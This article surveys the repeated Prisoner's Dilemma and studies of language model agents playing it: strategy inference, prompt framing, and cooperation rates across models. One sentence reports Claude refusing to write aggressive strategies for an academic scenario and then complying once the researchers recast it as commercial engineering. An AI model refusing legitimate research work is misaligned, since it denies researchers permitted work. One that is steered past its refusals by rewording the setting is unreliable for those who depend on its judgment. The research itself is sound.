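# Emergent behaviour in societies of language model agents playing the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

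## The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and societies of language model agents

The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma is a two-player game that researchers use to study how self-interested players come to cooperate. In each round, both players choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Defecting scores higher in any single round, but two players who both cooperate do better than two who both defect. Since about 2023, researchers have also given the game to large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to write replies to prompts. Some of these experiments have a population of models play each other repeatedly, and record which strategies spread and how much cooperation persists.

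According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles with this game's structure in 1950 as part of the RAND Corporation's work on game theory. Albert Tucker supplied the name and the story of two prisoners in separate cells, each tempted to confess at the other's expense. The same structure appears wherever restraint helps both sides but puts the one who shows it at a disadvantage. The political scientist Robert Axelrod gives the example of two industrial countries with barriers against each other's exports. Both would gain if both barriers were removed, but each does better by keeping its own.

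### A single round

Four payoffs define the game. A lone defector receives the temptation payoff T, two cooperators each receive the reward R, two defectors each receive the punishment P, and a lone cooperator receives the sucker's payoff S. The usual values are T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. Each cell below gives the row player's points first, then the column player's.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
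|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row earns 5 points by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If Column defects, Row earns 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Row therefore does better by defecting whatever Column does, and the same is true for Column. Two players who each follow their own interest end with 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Each player needs to know only their own payoffs to choose defection, and doesn't have to predict what the other will do. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only outcome in which neither player can gain by changing only their own move.

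Any payoffs with T > R > P > S produce the dilemma. For repeated play, researchers also require 2R > T + S, so that players cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by cooperating every round. With the usual values, taking turns earns each player an average of 2.5 points a round, compared with 3 for steady cooperation.

### When cooperation can last

Repetition changes players' incentives because a player can respond to a defection in the next round. How much this matters depends on the continuation probability δ, the chance that another round follows the current one. A game lasts 1/(1−δ) rounds on average, so δ = 0.9 gives an average of ten rounds. A payoff k rounds ahead is weighted by δᵏ, the probability that the game lasts that long.

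Suppose the other player cooperates until the first defection and then defects for ever. Cooperating throughout is worth R + δR + δ²R + …, or R/(1−δ). Defecting at once brings T now and P in every later round, which is worth T + δP/(1−δ). Cooperation is at least as good when

R/(1−δ) ≥ T + δP/(1−δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ (T−R)/(T−P) = 2/4 = 1/2.

No punishment in this game is harsher than permanent defection. Below one half, therefore, no threat of any kind can hold mutual cooperation together.

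A milder opponent needs a longer future. Tit-for-Tat cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, so a defector can buy its way back into favour with a single cooperative move. Because Tit-for-Tat looks back only one round, a player facing it has three consistent plans: cooperate always, defect always, or alternate. Constant defection meets constant defection after the first round, and the condition for deterring it is again δ ≥ 1/2. Alternation, starting with a defection, earns T, S, T, S and so on, which is worth (T + δS)/(1−δ²). Setting that against R/(1−δ) gives

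R(1+δ) ≥ T + δS, or δ ≥ (T−R)/(R−S) = 2/3.

Tit-for-Tat thus deters every deviation only when δ is at least 2/3, which means an expected game of three rounds or more. Experimenters can set δ above or below these thresholds. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) matched language models against classic strategies with a 10%, 25% or 75% chance of the game ending after each round (δ = 0.9, 0.75 or 0.25). At δ = 0.25, the expected future is far too short for the threat of retaliation to sustain cooperation.

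All of this assumes that nobody knows which round is the last. If both players know that the game runs for exactly 100 rounds, both defect in round 100 because there are no later rounds to affect. Nothing done in round 99 can then change what happens in round 100, so both defect in round 99 as well, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round, back to the first. Game theorists call this backward induction. It also works from any upper limit on the game's length, provided both players know the limit and each knows that the other knows it.

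The argument is valid, but it describes people's behaviour poorly. In long games of fixed length, people play much as they do in games of uncertain length until the last few rounds. One explanation is that the argument requires each player to be certain that the other is rational, that the other is certain of the same thing, and so on. If a player thinks there is even a small chance that the other will return cooperation, it can make sense to cooperate for many rounds. Most of the modern literature avoids the problem by having the game end at random.

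A high δ makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. Two players who always defect are in equilibrium at every value of δ, since neither gains by cooperating alone. The folk theorems show that when δ is high enough, there are equilibria in which both players cooperate in all of the rounds, in none, or in any fraction between. Finding out which outcome a population reaches therefore requires examining the strategies its members use.

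### The classic strategies

A strategy is a rule that gives a player's next move for every possible history of play. Five strategies recur throughout the research. The table also shows how two copies of each strategy play after one of them defects by mistake, because that is when the strategies differ most visibly.

| Strategy | Rule | Two copies after one mistaken defection |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-Tat | Cooperate first, then copy the other player's last move | Take turns defecting until another mistake |
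| Grim Trigger | Cooperate until the other player defects once, then defect for good | Both defect permanently from two rounds later |
| Win-Stay Lose-Shift | Cooperate first; repeat the last move after earning 5 or 3, change it after 1 or 0 | One round of mutual defection, then cooperation |
| Generous Tit-for-Tat | As Tit-for-Tat, but let some of the other player's defections pass | Take turns defecting until one lets a defection pass |
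| Always Defect | Defect in every round | No cooperation to lose |

Researchers model such accidents as noise, a fixed chance that a player's intended move is replaced by the other one. In a long enough game between two copies of Tit-for-Tat, any error rate below one half, however small, lowers the average payoff to (5+3+1+0)/4 = 2.25 points, the same as if both players tossed coins. Forgiving some defections repairs the damage, but forgiving too many invites exploitation. A formula by Per Molander gives the best rate of forgiveness as the smaller of 1−(T−R)/(R−S) and (R−P)/(T−P), which is one third for the usual payoffs. (The Stanford entry prints the formula but then gives 25%, apparently a slip.) Payne and Alloui-Cros use 10%, so strategies called Generous Tit-for-Tat can differ in how often they forgive.

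In *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat* (1993), Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund point out two advantages of Win-Stay Lose-Shift: it corrects occasional mistakes, and it exploits players who cooperate unconditionally. This exploitation protects cooperation, because defectors can easily invade a population that tolerates unconditional cooperators. About 90% of their simulation runs reached steady mutual cooperation, and strategies close to Win-Stay Lose-Shift dominated about nine in ten of those. Bruce Linster ran similar simulations with strategies that never made errors, and with that small change Grim Trigger usually took over more than half of the population instead.

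### Axelrod's tournaments

Axelrod's tournaments are the best-known attempt to find a good strategy by trial. For the first, described in *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980), he recruited mainly experts in game theory and had each submit a program. Each of the 14 entries played the others, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random, and the highest average score won. Anatol Rapoport's entry, Tit-for-Tat, came first. Axelrod then published the results, and Tit-for-Tat won again in a second tournament of 63 strategies, whose designers knew what had won the first.

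In *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), Axelrod traced a strategy's success to four properties: it avoids needless conflict by cooperating as long as the other player does, answers a defection promptly, forgives afterwards, and behaves clearly enough for the other player to adapt to it. In a match without noise, Tit-for-Tat can only tie with its opponent or finish 5 points behind. It won the tournaments because it drew a lot of cooperation from many opponents.

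In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the original Fortran programs running again and replayed the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-Tat won about 63% of the replays and a more elaborate relative of it, by Otto Borufsen, won 31%, so another program might have won the original tournament with different random draws. The field was also unusually friendly, with players cooperating in 75% of all moves. This is unsurprising, since many entrants had designed their programs with the winner of the first tournament in mind. With one to four outside strategies added, Tit-for-Tat still won more often than any other program, taking between 61% and 85% of the tournaments depending on the number of additions.

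Tit-for-Tat lost its lead when the changes were larger. With 1% noise, the cooperation rate fell to 65%, and the new winner cooperated less often than the average player. In a field of 272 strategies, most of them invented later, those whose rules came from machine learning took most of the top places. Borufsen's entry ranked highest among the originals, at 16th, and Tit-for-Tat finished below it.

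Glynatsi and Knight (2020), in *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance*, had already varied the field much more widely, drawing strategies at random from a pool of 195 for 45,686 tournaments. In ordinary tournaments, without noise or random endings, Tit-for-Tat's median finish was about a third of the way down the table. Where matches ended at random, defecting strategies dominated once the chance of ending reached about 10% a round, or δ = 0.9. Defection can dominate at a δ well above the thresholds of 1/2 and 2/3 because those thresholds mark when it is worthwhile to cooperate with a strategy that reciprocates, and a random field contains many strategies that do not.

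A strategy's success can depend more on which other strategies are playing than on how well it plays. At an anniversary tournament in 2004, a team from Southampton University entered 60 programs that could recognise one another and colluded to raise the scores of a few. Three of these programs took the top places.

### From programs to a society of agents

A language model agent is a large language model that receives a situation as text and replies with text that a program carries out as an action. In Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments, the prompt for each move contained the rules and payoffs, the chance that the match would end, and the moves so far against the current opponent. The model had to reply with some reasoning followed by a single letter, C or D. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) instead had models write a complete strategy in advance,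 which was then converted into ordinary code. Both studies used the payoffs given above.

The strategies of Axelrod's entrants can be read from their code. The working part of Rapoport's Tit-for-Tat, for example, is a single line that sets the next move equal to the opponent's last one, so anyone who reads it knows what the program will do in every case. An agent that picks its moves one at a time has no such line, and researchers have to infer its strategy from its choices. Because models usually generate text with some randomness, the same history can produce different moves.

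A synthetic society is a simulated population of agents whose payoffs depend on one another's choices. Several agents playing separate matches against a fixed program would not qualify. Several further features make the agents' interactions social. When agents meet repeatedly, a move can affect later rounds. Memory lets agents base their moves on earlier ones, and experimenters have unusual control over it because a model's only record of earlier play is what the prompt contains. Successful strategies become more common when agents copy them. Through reputation, an agent's next partner can learn how it treated the last one, and once agents respond to one another's conduct in this way, norms may form.

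Payne and Alloui-Cros began with 24 players, two of each of twelve kinds. In every phase, each player met every other once, making 276 matches, and kinds that scored well gained copies for the next phase. An agent saw only its history with its current opponent, so it could not tell whether that opponent had just defected against someone else.

Emergent behaviour here means a group pattern that arises from interaction and that could not be predicted by testing a single agent alone. (Writers on language models also use "emergent" in a separate sense, for abilities of a single model.) Cooperation among agents that always cooperate is not emergent, because testing one of them would predict it. A population of Tit-for-Tat players and constant defectors is more interesting. With δ = 0.9, two Tit-for-Tat players expect 30 points each from a match, and two defectors expect 10 each. When a defector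 meets a Tit-for-Tat player, the defector expects 14 points and the Tit-for-Tat player 9. If a share x of everyone's partners plays Tit-for-Tat, then Tit-for-Tat earns more on average than defection when 30x + 9(1−x) exceeds 14x + 10(1−x), that is, when x is greater than 1/17, or about 6%. If players switch to whichever strategy earns more, defection takes over a population that starts at 4% Tit-for-Tat, and Tit-for-Tat takes over one that starts at 8%, even though the two populations contain the same kinds of players. Axelrod made the same point in general terms when he wrote that cooperation can start from small clusters.

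Researchers build such societies out of language models for a practical reason and a scientific one. The practical reason is that people are beginning to give real tasks to autonomous agents, which will deal with other people's agents. Willis and colleagues argue that tests of a single model do not examine the collective result, and that if aggressive agents do better, competition could push a whole system towards outcomes that are worse for everyone. The scientific reason is that the agents might serve as models of people. They read a description of a situation and explain their choices, so they resemble the participants in a laboratory experiment more closely than a Fortran program does, and a researcher can run thousands of them under identical conditions. The practical use requires only that the simulated agents behave like the ones people will deploy, while the scientific use also requires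 that they behave like human beings.

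## How a language model chooses a move or writes a strategy

A language model has no built-in procedure for playing the Prisoner's Dilemma, so the experimenters' program has to run the game. In most experiments, the program repeats the same steps for each agent every round. It fills a prompt template with the rules and the latest results, searches the model's reply for a move, works out the points, and adds the round to the record that goes into the next prompt.

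### A single turn

A prompt for one round might read as follows.

> You will play several rounds with another player. In each round you both pick L or R, and neither of you sees the other's pick beforehand. If you both pick L, you each get 3 points. If you both pick R, you each get 1 point. If the picks differ, whoever picked R gets 5 points and whoever picked L gets 0. After each round, there is a 10% chance that the game ends. Try to earn as many points as you can over the whole game. Last round, you picked L and the other player picked R. Answer with a single letter.

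L means cooperation here and R means defection, although neither word appears. Each part of such a prompt can affect the choice.

The prompt can give the payoffs in sentences or in a matrix. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) uses sentences because Elif Akata and colleagues had found that this made results less dependent on formatting. The line about the game's length sets δ, here 0.9, though some experimenters announce a fixed number of rounds instead. The prompts in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) give a 70% chance of another round. They also state that either player may occasionally act by accident, which gives an agent some reason to forgive a defection.

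A small addition to how the prompt states the goal can greatly change how a model plays. In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) added the sentence "Maximize your own number of points" to a prompt that already described the final reward as the total number of points. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-4o had usually cooperated in the first round without this sentence, but with it they defected almost all the time. Cooperating is often the best way to earn many points in a repeated game, so the models seem to have interpreted the sentence as a request to be selfish.

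Prompts also differ in how much history they include, from just the last round to the last ten or the whole game, and this can change the results.

The final line of the prompt sets the format of the reply that the program has to read. A one-letter reply is easy to read but leaves the model no room to write out its reasoning. Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024), in *Nicer Than Humans*, asked for a move and a reason in a fixed format. Some replies contain no usable move. When Phelps and Russell (2023), in *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation*, had GPT-3.5 play in various roles, it refused or gave an invalid answer in about 10% of 32,400 games. They excluded those games from the analysis, which removed roughly 4% of games for cooperative roles and 14% for competitive ones.

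### Names and labels

Labels matter because a model's training data usually includes writing about the game. *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models* (Ong, 2026) tests whether models respond to the payoffs or to what they learned about the game in training. It swaps the payoffs of the two actions but keeps their names. In the swapped game, "defect" is the cooperative choice, so a model that cooperates in the usual version and responds to the payoffs should switch to "defect". The table gives the share of opening moves that were "defect", or its neutral substitute Y, when GPT-4o and the smaller Mistral-Nemo answered without reasoning first. Each figure comes from 20 runs.

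| Prompt | GPT-4o, usual payoffs | GPT-4o, swapped | Mistral-Nemo, usual payoffs | Mistral-Nemo, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the game | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Omits the name but keeps "cooperate" and "defect" | 0% | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| Calls the actions X and Y | 25% | 70% | 0% | 90% |

When the prompt named the game, neither model reacted to the swap. In the explanations that Ong quotes, both proposed Tit-for-Tat, which starts by cooperating. When the labels were neutral, asking GPT-4o to reason first helped, and it chose Y in every swapped run. When the prompt used the familiar words but didn't name the game, reasoning cut its rate of switching from 70% to 35%, apparently because it recognised the game and recalled some of the standard payoffs. Both models date from 2024, and the test covers only the first move. Still, a high cooperation rate in an experiment that names the game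 may partly reflect what the model has read about the game.

Neutral wording doesn't hide the game completely. In one of Ong's runs, GPT-4o worked out that Y meant cooperation. When Willis and colleagues disguised the dilemma in their 2025 study, for example as a negotiation over trade protocols, the models still came up with strategies from game theory. Labels can also introduce bias. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023) noticed in *Can Large Language Models Serve as Rational Players in Game Theory?* that GPT-3 preferred an action called U to one called V, so they repeated their trials with the payoffs of U and V swapped.

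### Single moves and written strategies

The most direct way to make a model play is to ask it for each move. Alternatively, the model can write a complete strategy in advance, which then runs as code.

In a 2025 study, Willis and colleagues had ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 25 strategies for each style of prompt and each of three attitudes (aggressive, cooperative and neutral). ChatGPT-4o converted all of them into Python, so that differences in coding skill would not affect the comparison. The researchers checked the code for safety, fixed bugs where the intended strategy was clear, and otherwise requested a new strategy. Claude often refused to write an aggressive strategy for a scenario about academics sharing their findings, but stopped refusing when the researchers changed the setting to commercial engineering.

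A model gives far fewer replies when it writes strategies than when it chooses every move. A tournament among 75 strategies has 2,775 matches, and at 1,000 rounds a match the players make 5.55 million moves. Asking a model for each move would take 5.55 million replies, whereas writing and coding the 75 strategies takes about 150.

Developers can also read a strategy written as code, test it and reject it before it acts on anyone's behalf. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran each program through every situation that could arise in a seven-round game with four players. A player in that game sees only how many of the other three cooperated, so each past round has four possible results, and there are 1 + 4 + 16 + … + 4⁶ = 5,461 possible histories. Because the code counts past moves, the result also depends less on how well a model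 reads a long list of them.

The main argument for asking move by move is that an agent can respond to something nobody foresaw. Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, matched models with 240 classic strategies and, in some games, changed the opponent's strategy partway through. Their best model took 3.7 rounds on average to recover from a change. (They also tested ten people, but the paper describes people as the faster adapters in one place and the slower in another.)

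A written strategy can adapt as well, since its next move may depend on the whole history of play. Willis and colleagues point out in the 2026 study that it fails to adapt only when play takes a course its rules don't cover. Models can also revise their strategies between matches. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), the prompt for each new program includes the opponent's previous program.

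When a model chooses each move as it plays, the results include any mistakes it makes in reading the record of play. A written strategy leaves out most of those mistakes, which makes it easier to isolate the model's strategic ideas. But an experiment meant to predict agents that decide move by move should include the mistakes, because they are part of how those agents behave.

### Testing whether a model follows the game

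A model that has misread the payoffs can still produce a believable series of moves, because no sequence of cooperation and defection is wrong in itself. Fontana and colleagues therefore quizzed models on the game before interpreting their play. They used Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5, all now several generations old. They asked about the rules, such as the lowest possible payoff in a round, and about the game so far, such as what a player had done in a particular round or how many points a player had. They asked these questions in every round of three 100-round games, and accuracy on most questions was between 80% and 100%. Llama 2 struggled to add up the points itself, but its answers about totals became almost perfect once the prompt supplied the sums.

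Each model then played 100-round games against opponents that cooperated at random with a fixed probability, repeating each game 100 times. Llama 2 hardly ever cooperated when that probability was 40% or lower, but its cooperation rose steeply once the probability reached 60% to 70%. Llama 3 cooperated in less than 30% of rounds unless the opponent always cooperated. GPT-3.5 cooperated in 20% to 40% of rounds even against opponents that mostly defected, but never cooperated fully with any opponent.

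These opponents ignored the model's moves, so cooperating could not get them to cooperate in return. Against an opponent that cooperates with probability α, defecting earns an average of 4α + 1 points a round and cooperating earns 3α. A model that pursued points, as the prompt asked, should have defected steadily once it noticed this. A model can therefore answer questions about the rules correctly and still fail to work out which move earns more points.

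Noticing whether an opponent is responding to one's moves is a separate skill. Fan and colleagues tested it with ten-round games of Rock-Paper-Scissors. GPT-4 needed about three rounds to beat an opponent that always made the same move, and it also improved against one that cycled through the moves. It had only a slight advantage over older models against an opponent that copied the model's last move, even though the model could win by playing whatever beats that move. Detecting a copier requires comparing both players' moves, whereas a cycle shows in the opponent's moves alone. Tit-for-Tat also copies the other player's last move, so an agent that misses the pattern cannot tell that its opponent will return its cooperation. Willis and colleagues cited this weakness as a reason for having models write strategies.

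In another game, Fan and colleagues found that GPT-4 predicted the opponent's move correctly at least 95% of the time but chose the best reply in only 60% to 75% of trials. When they gave it the prediction, it chose the best reply every time.

Larger models and more reasoning do not reliably fix such problems. *Beyond Successful Play* (2026) reports a game between a hider and a seeker, in which the opponent could model how the other player learns. The 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 scored worse in both roles than the 3-billion-parameter version, and asking models to reason more did not consistently improve their scores.

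### Giving the agent a character

Phelps and Russell ran one of the first tests of whether a language model's moves match a character described to it in words. They gave GPT-3.5 roles such as a selfless philanthropist or a ruthless trader, and presented the dilemma as six rounds of choosing between two investment projects. They randomly varied the labels, the order of the options and the capitalisation so that no single wording could account for the result. GPT-3.5 cooperated in 67% of moves when given altruistic roles, 62% with cooperative roles, 56% in a control group, 41% with selfish roles and 34% with competitive roles.

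The roles were better at changing how much the agents cooperated than when they cooperated. Cooperative characters treated a Tit-for-Tat partner that opened with a defection much like a partner that always defected, although only the Tit-for-Tat partner would have reciprocated cooperation.

### From replies to probabilities

Researchers can recover a strategy from a model's replies by asking it the same question many times. Pal and colleagues did this with five models, using a neutral prompt that contained only the last round's result. A round can end in four ways, so there are five situations including the opening move, and the researchers posed each one 50 times. The share of cooperative replies in each situation estimates the probability that the model cooperates there. The five probabilities define a memory-one strategy, which ignores everything before the last round.

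| Model | First round | Both cooperated | It cooperated, other defected | It defected, other cooperated | Both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| GPT-4o | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.98 | 0.56 |

GPT-4o played Grim Trigger, and Gemini played a strategy resembling Win-Stay Lose-Shift. Claude played Forgiver, which defects only after the other player has exploited it. The fifth model, GPT-5, played a strategy between Win-Stay Lose-Shift and Forgiver.

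These numbers make it possible to predict play against opponents the model has never met. Suppose Llama's strategy faces a constant defector. If Llama has just cooperated, it cooperates again with probability 0.26, and if it has just defected, it cooperates with probability 0.56. Let q be the share of rounds in which it cooperates in the long run. Then

q = 0.26q + 0.56(1−q), which gives q = 0.56/1.30 ≈ 0.43.

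The defector averages 5 × 0.43 + 1 × 0.57 ≈ 2.7 points a round, less than the 3 it could have earned through mutual cooperation.

Claude's strategy is easier to exploit. Against a constant defector it alternates between cooperating and defecting, so the defector earns 5, 1, 5, 1 and so on, an average of 3 per round. A cooperator also averages 3, so the defector gains nothing in an endless game. If the game may end, the defector earns more than a cooperator, because each 5 comes before a 1. Accordingly, Pal and colleagues found that all five models' strategies were Nash equilibria in an infinitely long game, but only GPT-4o's and Llama's were in games averaging 100 rounds.

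### When the game changes

The same study tested whether the models adjust sensibly when the expected game gets shorter, which should make players less tolerant. The prompts gave a 1%, 10%, 20% or 50% chance of the game ending after each round, so δ ranged from 0.99 to 0.5. Gemini and GPT-5 did become less cooperative in some situations as the chance rose, but their strategies were not equilibria at any of the δ values tested. Claude used Forgiver throughout. Llama switched to Grim Trigger as soon as the prompt mentioned a chance of ending, but ignored the size of that chance. Ignoring the size did Llama no harm, because Grim Trigger can sustain cooperation down to δ = 1/2, the lowest value tested.

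Pal and colleagues set the reward for mutual cooperation at 10 and raised x, the extra amount a player earns by defecting, from 0 to 10. As x grew, GPT-5 moved from the Forgiver strategy to almost constant defection. Claude did not change its strategy until x reached 10, where mutual defection gives players the same payoff as mutual cooperation. Llama's tendency to cooperate fell overall, but with some unexplained rises.

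The models also played each other for ten rounds. When the prompt described the game as lasting at least ten rounds, all of them cooperated throughout. When it specified exactly ten, GPT-5 defected in the last round and the other four still cooperated. None of the models used backward induction, and those four did not take even its first step, which is to defect in a known last round.

A single sentence of framing could greatly change how the models played. "Exploit the other agent as much as possible" made all five models defect almost constantly, and "Be a saint" made four of them cooperate unconditionally. Even "Play like a pro" moved Llama from a forgiving strategy to Grim Trigger. The models responded more reliably to instructions about attitude than to changes in the game itself, and none behaved sensibly in every test.

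Inconsistency did not always lower a model's score. Pal and colleagues ran tournaments among the five models' strategies under 15 versions of the game, and Claude's came first in 12. Most of its opponents were willing to cooperate, and Forgiver loses most against constant defectors.

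## How cooperative different models are

In Pal and colleagues' tests, five leading models mostly cooperated with one another. Across a wider set of models, cooperation rates range from almost zero to more than 70%, so when every agent in a society uses the same model, the choice of model may determine much of the result.

### GPT-4 and the player that defected once

*Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the first systematic comparisons. GPT-4, Claude 2, Llama 2 and two older OpenAI models played 1,224 games of ten rounds each, with the number of rounds stated in the prompt. In the version of the Prisoner's Dilemma that the researchers studied most closely, mutual cooperation earned each player 8 points, mutual defection earned each 5, and a lone defector earned 10 while the other player earned none. The models also played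 against three simple programs: one that always cooperated, one that always defected, and one that defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine.

GPT-4 cooperated for all ten rounds with a copy of itself. Against the program that defected once, it cooperated in the first round and then defected in all the others. This unforgiving strategy gave GPT-4 90 points, whereas it would have scored 72 if it had kept cooperating. The other player ended with 10 points instead of 82.

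Changing the labels, currencies and cover stories made little difference. When the researchers told GPT-4 that the other player would defect once and then cooperate, it still defected in all ten rounds, so it was not defecting because it had missed the pattern. But it resumed cooperating when the prompt mentioned that the other player sometimes made mistakes.

Akata and colleagues also had 195 people play ten rounds against GPT-4, telling them that the opponent might be a person or a machine. For some participants GPT-4 chose its move directly, and for the rest it first predicted the person's move. Predicting first slightly raised the rate of joint cooperation, left people's scores about the same, and made people more likely to guess that they had played a human. Every participant faced GPT-4, so the trial cannot show how they would have treated one another.

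### Twenty-five models compared

Felipe Affonso's *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* covers 25 models from seven companies, 38 games and 826,990 decisions. The models scored similarly on games of coordination and competition, and differed most on cooperation, which Affonso measured with ten games. Four are versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Three are public goods games, a many-player form of the dilemma in which each contribution grows by a fixed factor and everyone gets an equal share of the total. The other three are group dilemmas such as sharing a common resource. The games lasted ten rounds, as stated in the prompt.

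The table gives cooperation rates for ten of the models over all moves, after the other player cooperated, and after the other player defected.

| Model | Opponents | All moves | After cooperation | After defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Fixed strategies | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Models and fixed strategies | 56.8% | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Fixed strategies | 56.2% | 77.5% | 2.8% |
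| GPT-4.1 | Fixed strategies | 53.7% | 72.2% | 1.5% |
| GPT-4o Mini | Models and fixed strategies | 50.3% | 67.2% | 18.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | Fixed strategies | 48.4% | 64.8% | 4.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Models and fixed strategies | 39.8% | 68.5% | 5.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Models and fixed strategies | 19.9% | 14.3% | 22.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Models and fixed strategies | 8.3% | 12.5% | 6.1% |
| GPT-5 Nano | Models and fixed strategies | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% |

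The highest and lowest cooperation rates come from different tests. In one, sixteen models, most of them cheap to run, played one another, copies of themselves and a set of fixed strategies, with five trials per pairing. In the other, nine frontier models (the companies' more capable ones) played only the fixed strategies, with one trial per pairing, so Claude Opus 4.6 never played GPT-5 Nano or any other model.

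Claude Opus 4.6's cooperation rate of 71.5% is roughly what a player who returns like for like would get, so it doesn't imply unconditional kindness. Affonso used 13 fixed strategies in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and eight of them keep cooperating with anyone who cooperates. Against the full set, Tit-for-Tat would cooperate in about 78% of its moves and Grim Trigger in about 67%, or about 61% if it also defected in the last round.

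The pooled rates have another weakness. In one of the four Prisoner's Dilemmas, a lone defector gets 7 points while players who both cooperate still get 3 each, so players score more by taking turns exploiting each other than by always cooperating. Players who took turns would have a cooperation rate of only 50%.

### What happens in the last round

The models knew when the game would end, so Affonso could check whether they stopped cooperating in the last round, when retaliation was no longer possible. According to the studies Affonso cites, 10% to 20% of people typically still cooperate in the last round of such games. The models showed three broad patterns.

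| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 54.1% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 cooperated to the end. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of its moves up to round 9 and never in round 10. GPT-5 Nano defected throughout. Models from the same company did not always behave alike. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cut its cooperation almost in half in the last round, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 behaved much like Gemini 3 Pro.

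Affonso suggests that the Claude models may value cooperation in itself, because their explanations mention fairness and mutual benefit even in round 10. The models may instead have failed to apply backward induction, and Affonso acknowledges that the experiment cannot distinguish between these possibilities. Gemini 3 Pro applied only the first step of backward induction, which is to defect in the final round, as GPT-5 did in Pal and colleagues' ten-round games.

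In a society of copies of the same model, defecting only in the last round lowers scores very little. In a ten-round game with the usual payoffs, two players who do this earn 28 points each, compared with 30 for full cooperation and 10 for constant defection. A player that cooperates to the end takes a larger risk, because an opponent that knows this can defect in the last round and earn 5 points while the cooperator earns 0 for that round.

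### How models respond to each other's moves

Affonso also sorted the models by how often they cooperated just after the other player had cooperated and just after it had defected. "Strict reciprocators" cooperate more than 60% of the time after cooperation and less than 10% after a defection. Claude Opus 4.6 is one, with rates of 92.8% and 4.5%. "Grudge-holders" also cooperate more than 60% of the time after cooperation, but less than 3% after a defection. Gemini 3 Flash is one, with rates of 83.6% and 0.3%. "Unconditional defectors" such as GPT-5 Nano rarely cooperate in either case. Several other models show moderate or weak reciprocity. Llama 3.3 is the only "anti-reciprocator", because it cooperated more often after a defection than after cooperation.

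The difference between strict reciprocators and grudge-holders is small. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro have different labels, but Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated after about 8 of 179 defections and Gemini 3 Pro after about 5 of 181. The study lists GPT-4.1 as a strict reciprocator, although it meets the definition of a grudge-holder.

The measure also doesn't capture grudges very well. Tit-for-Tat never cooperates right after a defection, so by these definitions it would count as a grudge-holder, although it forgives as soon as the other player cooperates again. Telling it apart from Grim Trigger requires looking at what a player does when someone who defected earlier has gone back to cooperating. Akata and colleagues tested this with a program that defected only once.

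Llama 3.3 70B's behaviour can depend heavily on the experiment. It showed an anti-reciprocal pattern in Affonso's study but cooperated in every round of Pal and colleagues' ten-round games. Both studies announced the number of rounds and used neutral letters for the moves, but Affonso's supplementary notes describe a randomisation in which the letter for cooperation could change from one round to the next. A model that copied letters from the record of play without accounting for changes in their meaning would then respond to the wrong moves. This may account for some of the anti-reciprocal pattern, though the studies also differed in their opponents and games.

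*More at Stake* (2026) found that cooperation varied with the language of the prompt and the size of the payoffs, and warned against treating cooperativeness as a fixed trait of a model. When no payoff in the prompt exceeded 1, all five models tested cooperated more if the prompt gave them a selfish character than if it gave them a cooperative one. When the payoffs were larger, Claude and Gemini cooperated more with the cooperative character. Multiplying every payoff by the same number leaves the game's incentives unchanged, so a player who reasoned only from incentives would not change its behaviour.

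A model's behaviour partly carries over from one situation to another. *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* (Za, Panos and Čuhel, 2026) analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models. On average, a model's choices in 5 to 10 scenarios predicted about half of the variation in its behaviour in new scenarios (R² = 0.51).

### Changes from one generation to the next

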